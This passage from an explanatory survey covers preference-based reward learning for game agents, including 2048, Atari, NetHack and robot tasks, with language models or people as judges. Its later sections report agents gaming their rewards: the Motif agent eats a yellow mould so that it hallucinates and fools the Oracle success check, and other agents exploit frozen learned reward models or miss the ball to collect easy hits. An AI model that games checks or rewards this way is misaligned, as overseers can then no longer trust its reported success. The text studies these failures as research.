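| Human novices | – | 4,540 | – |
| o3-mini | – | 5,060 | – |
| o3 | 7,130 | 6,980 | – |

The figures are in points. Hu and colleagues report ten times the base-2 logarithm of the points, so the first column gives their averages converted back to points. Most scores come from only a few games. The two results for GPT-5 show how much the set-up affects the score.

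GPT-4o played about as well as a random player in *Orak*. It did somewhat better in *lmgame-Bench* when it received the board as text, notes on its earlier moves and advice to keep the largest tile in a corner. From screenshots alone, it scored only about 130 points. MergeRL's average of 2,100 to 2,300 points was higher than GPT-4o's in both *Orak* and *lmgame-Bench*. In *Merge and Conquer* (2025), GPT-4o never got beyond a 256-tile.

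Models that reason at length before answering did much better. OpenAI's o3 built a 1024-tile in two of its five games in *Orak*, and its best game scored about 11,460 points in 685 moves. The prompt contained only the rules and a general instruction to keep the board flexible, but o3 still arranged its tiles as experienced players do.

A language model that plays 2048 poorly can still be useful for comparing boards. Choosing a slide requires working out exactly where every tile will go, and one mistake can ruin the game, while comparing two boards may only require counting the empty cells and finding the largest tile. A very low score can also have little to do with strategy. *ProAct* ended a game after ten slides in a row that moved nothing, which probably explains why Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored far less than random play.

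However, GPT-4o also made mistakes when it only had to describe a board. Hu and colleagues reproduce some of its comments on its own games, including one on this position:

```
  2   16    8    .
  8   32   16    4
256   16    4    2
  2    8    .    2
```

GPT-4o described the 256 tile as safe in a corner, but it is on the left edge, one cell above the corner. The last move was a slide to the left, which could not have moved the tile into the corner. This is one example from a different model, but the mistake concerns the feature that GPT-4 was supposed to teach MergeRL.

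### Newer models and other judges

Yu and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to play 2048 without relying on another model's opinion of the boards. They searched ahead from its positions in the real game, turned the results into short explanations of why one slide was better than another, and trained the model to imitate about 25,000 of these explanations. Its average score rose from 721 to 3,335 points.

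They then estimated how good each slide was by playing many random games from the resulting board and averaging the points. Further training on these estimates raised the model's score to 4,504, slightly above GPT-5's. Playing 1,000 of these random games took less than three seconds. The estimates are based only on the score, but they take into account each slide's later consequences, as a good judge would.

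The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. In most newer tests, the model writes a program that plays the game. *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave such programs the exact board. Claude Sonnet 4.6's program scored highest, with 4,223 points, and GPT-5.4 Mini's scored 2,509. Three of the 13 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 0, probably because their code was faulty, since almost any working program would score something.

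Agents that can test and revise their programs do far better. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes models that added expectimax search to a weak 2048 program and adjusted how it weighed empty cells, tile order and large tiles. The mean score on 16 hidden games rose from 23,184 to 38,626. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), coding agents wrote complete 2048 players in C that had one second of processor time per game. Two groups of these players averaged about 113,000 and 121,000 points, far below the 625,377 of the best n-tuple program.

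These scores come partly from search, so they do not measure how well the models would compare two boards directly. They do suggest another way to build a judge. A language model could write one formula for evaluating boards, test it in real games and use it to label any number of pairs. The formula would give the same answer every time and take almost no compute to run.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

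Researchers could first test GPT-4's preferences directly on several thousand pairs of boards, generated as in MergeRL's two-continuation version. A strong n-tuple program would play each board to the end many times, and the researchers would count how often GPT-4 prefers the board from which the program scores more additional points on average. They would count close and clear cases separately. A rule that always prefers the board with more empty cells would be a useful comparison, since a language model that can't beat it is not worth its cost.

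The researchers would then train five versions of the DQN on the same number of moves, with the same network, replay method and discount factor. The four versions with comparisons would also use the same pairs of boards.

| Source of the comparisons | Purpose |
|---|---|
| None | Shows what the score alone teaches this network |
| Random answers | Shows whether the extra loss changes training by itself |
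| More empty cells | Shows whether a one-line rule is enough |
| Language model | Tests MergeRL's idea |
| Strong n-tuple program | Shows what a nearly perfect judge could add |

The weight of the preference loss needs to be tuned separately in each version, over a range that extends well above 36. The final tests should exclude random moves and slides that leave the board unchanged, and should report points, moves and largest tiles from the same games. Anyone could then check the figures against the scoring rules.

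Each version also needs many training runs. If scores from runs of the same version have a standard deviation of 300 points, ten runs per version give the difference between two versions a standard error of about 134 points, too large to reliably detect a gain of 100 points. The researchers would need 72 runs of each version to reduce the standard error to 50 points.

If even the n-tuple program's answers do not help, the problem is in the loss or the network. If they help but the language model's answers do not, the language model is too weak a judge. If the language model's answers help only as much as counting empty cells, the agent has learned a simple rule that a designer could have written.

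The length of training matters most for the claim that the score lacks strategy. To test that claim, the researchers would have to train the version without comparisons until it stops improving, which may take millions of games. If that version eventually catches up, GPT-4's answers saved time, but the DQN could have learned the same things from the score alone. If it levels off at a lower score, the preferences gave this DQN information it could not learn from points, even though n-tuple programs can.

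## Preferences from people and AI models in other games

MergeRL keeps the 2048 score and adds a small loss for the judge's preferences. Most larger experiments train a separate network, the *reward model*, to predict the judge's answers, and give the agent its output as a reward. Some discard the game score, so the agent learns its task only from the judge's preferences. Others add the learned reward to the score to help agents that learn poorly from the score alone.

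### Atari games without the score

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents on seven Atari games without showing them the score, which was blacked out on the screen, or the signals for a lost life and the end of a game. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each 25 moves (1.7 seconds) long, and chose the clip in which better things happened. A reward model learned from these choices to assign a reward to every moment. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the clip with the higher total reward was more likely to be chosen.

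These segment preferences were short-sighted because the instructions required the contractors to judge only what happened in the clip and ignore how many lives the agent had left or which level it had reached. The agent therefore had to work out the long-term consequences itself, as it would with a score.

In Enduro, a racing game that rewards passing other cars, the agent trained on 5,500 human answers beat one trained on the score. Both used A3C, a method that adjusts a policy directly. Random moves rarely pass a car, so the agent trained on the score learned little at first, while the contractors rewarded any progress towards passing. Their preferences helped with exploration, although a DQN trained on the score did about as well.

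In most of the other games, human answers worked about as well as, or slightly worse than, answers from a simulated judge that always picked the clip with more points. With 3,300 answers from the simulated judge, the agent played BeamRider and Pong nearly as well as an agent trained on the score. In Breakout and Space Invaders, it never reached that level, even though the judge's answers came from the score. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human answers never finished the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human judges comes from a single run.

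On eight simulated robot tasks, training with a reward model learned from 1,400 simulated answers worked slightly better than training with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to reward behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, which would make credit assignment easier.

Preferences can also define a goal that has no score. The researchers taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in less than an hour. With about 1,300 comparisons, an Enduro agent learned to drive alongside the other cars instead of passing them.

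### The same method with a Q-network

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) replaced the score in nine games with a learned reward. Their agent, based on DQN, first imitated recordings of an expert player and then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons, most of them made by a simulated judge. The table compares this agent's scores with those of the same kind of agent trained on the recordings and the true score.

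| Game | Learned reward | True score |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

The learned reward did worse in seven of the nine games. But the judge saw less than 1% of the agent's play, while the agent in the last column received the score on every move.

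Comparisons also convey the size of a reward poorly. A judge who never errs gives the same answer whether the choice is between 11 points and 10 or between 100 and 10. To learn that 100 is much more than 10, the reward model needs comparisons such as a clip with one 100-point event against a clip with five 10-point events. In Seaquest, the judge's answers did not show how much more the agent earns by delivering a full load of divers than by shooting enemies. The agent also never learned to surface for air. The simulated judge penalised the end of a game only slightly, and the agent gained more time for shooting by staying down.

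Scores depended on the learning algorithm as well as the training signal. Ibarz and colleagues compared their DQN with the earlier A3C agent, both trained on simulated preferences without recordings. The DQN scored 100 in Breakout and 1,600 in Enduro, while A3C scored 20 and 0. In BeamRider, A3C scored 10,000 and the DQN scored 3,000.

### Montezuma's Revenge again

Preferences alone produced no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. An agent that moves almost at random produces clips in which it scores no points, so a judge who looks only at points calls nearly every pair a tie, and these comparisons do not get the agent to the first key in Montezuma's Revenge.

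Recordings solved this part of the problem. An agent that had the recordings and learned to prefer clips from them to its own early clips reached the 3,000 points in the table, while the expert's own games averaged 33,220.

A human judge could in principle help the agent more than a simulated one by preferring clips in which the explorer heads for the key. The contractors did favour clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a particular direction, but this created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", in which the agent repeated fruitless behaviour. The contractors also penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. Human answers worked clearly worse than simulated ones in this game.

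### A language model that reads NetHack's messages

Comparisons by people later became a standard way to train chatbots. Because people's answers are expensive, researchers also began to ask language models for comparisons. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) did so for NetHack, a game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon, fights monsters and collects treasure. On 10% to 20% of screens, the game displays a short message, such as "The door opens."

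The researchers prompted the 70-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 2 to judge which message in each of 500,000 pairs of these messages was more likely to lead to progress. The prompt listed killing monsters, collecting gold and descending as ways to raise the score. A reward model then learned to score each message. To reduce noise, the researchers set the lower half of these rewards to zero. They also divided each reward by the cube of the number of times the message had appeared in the current game, so a second appearance earned an eighth as much as the first.

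An agent trained only on this learned reward finished with a higher game score than an agent trained on the game score itself. Training on the sum of both rewards worked better still. The score-trained agent hurried down the dungeon for points before it was strong enough to survive there. The agent trained only on the learned reward killed more monsters, gained experience and lived longer.

This is the best evidence so far that a judge can correct short-sighted play. Klissarov and colleagues attribute the gain to both exploration and credit assignment. The language model prefers an opened door to a wall because doors tend to lead to other areas, so the agent receives a reward well before it finds anything of value. They compare such a reward to a value function. They did not measure the two effects separately, but the evidence for exploration is clear. In tasks that reward the agent only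 for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon, agents succeeded with *Motif*'s reward but not with the task reward alone or with RND's novelty bonus.

The language model's knowledge mattered, since an agent that received the same reward for every message was not competitive. But the knowledge needed may be quite simple. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) tested a reward based on how closely the words of a message resembled the words of the goal, again reduced for repeats. This reward matched or came close to *Motif* on the main tasks, but it failed when the goal required understanding a sentence. The agent behaved almost identically whether the goal was to collect gold without killing monsters or to kill monsters without collecting gold. With a language model's labels, the two goals produced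 clearly different agents.

These results do not show that NetHack's score lacks the necessary information. The agents that learned from it used one method and a limited amount of play, and the 2048 results show that the method and the amount of play can both make a large difference.

#### Labels gathered during training

*Motif* took its messages from agents at different points in a billion-step training run that used the game score as the reward. This is a drawback for a method meant to help where a useful reward is missing. ONI, a system by Zheng and colleagues, instead sends messages to the language model while the agent trains. A small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, labelled about 810,000 messages over two billion steps.

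They tried three ways of using the labels: storing a "helpful" or "unhelpful" label for each message, training a classifier on those labels, and training a ranking model on pairs, as in *Motif*. When they added the classifier's reward to the task's reward, the agent matched *Motif* on every task except one that requires finding a character called the Oracle. With no game reward, the agent beat *Motif* on three of four measures of progress.

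The ranking model did no better than the classifier. The judge's opinion of each message apparently provided the useful information for these tasks, and comparisons were only one way to collect it. The agents saw only the early part of NetHack, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that rankings would help more where messages vary more.

#### Choosing a different goal

Klissarov and colleagues changed one sentence of the prompt and produced agents that collected 106% more gold or killed 150% more monsters than an agent whose prompt named no goal. A prompt that favoured descending raised the number of descents by 17%.

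The learned reward also changed how the agent treated its pet, an animal that accompanies the player. Killing the pet earns points and stops it from killing monsters that the agent could kill for points. The score-trained agent killed its pet in 99.4% of games. The agent trained only on the learned reward did so in about 33%, although this figure varied widely between runs. The prompt did not mention pets, so the preference for sparing them came from the judge. Training on the score could not have taught this preference, because the score rewards killing the pet.

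### The hallucinated Oracle

In the Oracle task, the agent receives 50 points for finding the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. *Motif*'s agent, trained on the task's reward and the learned reward together, succeeded in about 30% of games, though it almost never left the first level. Earlier methods without human demonstrations had made no meaningful progress on the task.

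The agent had found a loophole. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mould, killed it and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations. It then stayed near another monster without attacking. When a player hallucinates, monsters' appearances keep changing, and once this monster looked like the Oracle, the program that checked for success ended the task and gave the reward.

The program's test for success was at fault, not the language model's preferences. An agent trained only on the task's reward did not discover the trick, because it lacked the skills to survive that long. With the learned reward, the agent gained those skills, and the task's reward then encouraged it to use them for the trick. When Klissarov and colleagues stopped counting hallucinated Oracles as successes, the agent succeeded less often but still found the real Oracle in some games.

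A reworded prompt with nearly the same meaning led the agent to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle. The rewording made no significant difference on the ordinary score.

### Comparing single images

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) is the experiment closest to pure state preferences. A model that understands images and text received a one-sentence goal and two pictures from the agent's experience, and chose the picture in which the agent was closer to it. A reward model trained on these choices replaced the task's reward.

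The seven simulated tasks included balancing a pole, opening a drawer and straightening a rope. Google's Gemini-Pro answered up to 20,000 questions per task. It judged folded cloth poorly, so OpenAI's GPT-4V answered the questions for that task, with a limit of 500. On the other six tasks, the agent trained on Gemini-Pro's answers did at least as well as one trained on preferences calculated from the true reward.

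Training on the model's preferences worked better than training on the official reward in one task, pushing a cube into a hole. The official reward also gives the robot credit for grasping the cube, which the task does not require, while the model's preferences depended only on how close the cube was to the hole. The gain probably came from describing the goal more accurately.

Comparisons also worked better than asking the same model to score each picture from 0 to 1. In the drawer task, most scores were apparently 0, so the reward model learned to predict 0 everywhere. Another method, which needs even less computation, measures how similar a picture is to a description of the task. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it solved only the pole task. *Preference VLM* (2025) measured this similarity throughout an expert's successful attempt and found that it reflected only part of the progress. The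 paper concludes that such models need fine-tuning on human feedback.

These tasks suit state preferences unusually well. A half-open drawer is visibly closer to the goal than a closed one, so a judge can estimate the state's value fairly well from the current picture. The method assumes that a picture, or a short series, shows how well the agent is doing. A judge comparing 2048 boards, however, has to predict hundreds of moves. Wang and colleagues left longer tasks to future work and suggested splitting them into shorter ones.

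Christiano and colleagues found comparisons of single moments much less informative than comparisons of clips on their robot tasks, and would have needed many more of them to get the same results. But their simulated judge compared the reward at each moment, not how well the robot could continue from there, so this result is only weak evidence about judgements of state value.

### Rankings of whole games

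A judge who sees a complete game doesn't have to predict how it ends. Ju, Hei and colleagues (2024), in *ELO-Rated Sequence Rewards*, gave every game an Elo rating, as if the agent's games were chess players competing with one another. If game A has rating U_A and game B has rating U_B, the expected result for A is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((U_B − U_A)/η))

When the judge prefers A, A's rating rises by K(1 − E), and the method divides this change equally among A's moves. The setting η determines how large a rating gap must be to make a preference predictable, and K is 4% of η.

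Suppose games last 2,000 moves on average and η is 20, so K is 0.8. If A and B have equal ratings, E is 0.5. A's rating then rises by 0.4, and the estimated value of each of its 2,000 moves rises by 0.0002, whether the move was good or pointless. The network can distinguish good moves from pointless ones only over many games, because good moves occur more often in the preferred games.

Ju and colleagues tested this on four Atari games of up to 5,000 steps, with the ranking in place of the score. Agents generally learned faster and reached better policies than with plain PPO or earlier methods of dividing a final reward. The results depended strongly on η, and training collapsed when η was too large.

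A fixed rule, rather than a person, ranked the games of Pong. It ranked games by final margin, and if two lost games had the same margin, it ranked the longer one higher. This tiebreak is useful because a beginner who loses every game 21–0 can learn from the length of the games but not from the margin. The experiment tests a way of turning rankings into rewards, and leaves open whether a human or AI judge could supply good rankings.

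### Judges who see only the surface

*Motif*'s judge received only the two messages it was comparing, without information about the agent's health or nearby monsters. It also tended to choose longer messages.

Asking the judge to describe and analyse its input before choosing can help. When Wang and colleagues asked for an immediate choice instead, results got worse on three of four tasks. A more capable judge can also help. In the first NetHack experiments, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 led to more successes than the 13- and 7-billion versions. With the newer Llama 3.1, Zheng and colleagues found no significant difference between 8 and 70 billion parameters, so the smaller model was good enough for those messages.

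In 2048, the judge can see the whole board. The difficulty is predicting how a long game will end, and none of these experiments measured how well a judge can do that.

### Wrong answers

Ibarz and colleagues' contractors gave wrong answers 5% to 10% of the time. Simulated errors at this rate had little effect in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Most clips from that game contain no points and tie when compared, so the reward model depends on a few informative answers, and each mistake among them probably matters more.

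To allow for errors, both Atari experiments modelled the judge as answering at random 10% of the time. If P is the Bradley–Terry probability of an answer, the reward model uses 0.9P + 0.05 instead. Suppose an answer has a Bradley–Terry probability of 0.1% and the judge chooses it anyway. Without the allowance, the training gradient with respect to the difference between the two scores has a size of almost 1, the maximum. With the allowance, its size is about 0.02, so an obvious mistake hardly changes the scores.

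Wang and colleagues found that their judges were right more often than wrong on every task, but were generally less accurate the more alike the two pictures were. This is a problem for an agent choosing its next move, because it has to compare states that are nearly the same. The reward model can partly make up for this by learning from clear cases and estimating what lies between them. In the robot tasks, its output was noisy and had many false peaks along an expert's path, but it was good enough to train successful policies.

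### The cost of answers

Each comparison carries little information. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) treats this as an important limitation and proposes choosing the questions expected to give the learner the most information. A simple version of this idea did not reliably help in the Atari experiments. Christiano and colleagues chose pairs on which the predictions of several reward models differed, which made results worse on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found no improvement over random pairs.

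People's answers cost little. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. Their agents needed about one answer for every 9,000 moves. ONI used one for every 2,500, while MergeRL was scheduled to use one for every ten. Christiano's agents and ONI needed fewer answers because their reward models applied what they had learned to every later move.

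More labels do not always help. When ONI's language model ran on four processors instead of one, it produced many more labels, but performance did not improve significantly. With only 1% of the labels, the classifier still performed about as well, but the method that looked up stored labels did much worse.

The choice of examples mattered more. When Zheng and colleagues removed duplicate messages before forming pairs, the ranking version failed to learn. They suspect it was then trained on too few examples of the most common messages, such as the blank one, whose rewards the agent receives constantly.

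### Agents that exploit the learned reward

As an agent improves, it reaches states unlike any the judge has compared. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their answers at the start of training, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. These agents played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

Ibarz and colleagues tested this more directly by training new agents from scratch on reward models that came from successful runs and were no longer updated. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents learned behaviour that raised their predicted reward while their real score collapsed. A fixed reward model did not work significantly better in any game than one that was still learning alongside the agent.

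Their remedy was to keep asking the judge. Once an agent starts to exploit a mistake, the behaviour appears in new clips, and the judge can rate those clips lower. They found lasting exploitation only when they stopped collecting answers. *Motif* worked without new answers, perhaps because its messages came from agents at many stages of training.

Asking the judge for new preferences does not help if the judge prefers the wrong behavior. In Pong and Breakout, the human judges valued hitting the ball more than scoring, so it was sometimes worthwhile for the agent to miss the ball and get an easy hit after the restart.

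Potential-based shaping would remove the incentive to collect the same reward repeatedly, because an agent that gains reward by entering a favoured state loses the same amount when it leaves.

But a designer can use a potential only when the preferences are added to the score, as they were in most of the NetHack experiments. If a potential were the only reward, every policy would have the same return and the agent would have no goal. Instead of a potential, *Motif* and ONI used smaller rewards for repeated messages. Without this reduction, *Motif*'s agent got stuck trying to interact with armour and weapons that its available actions did not let it use.
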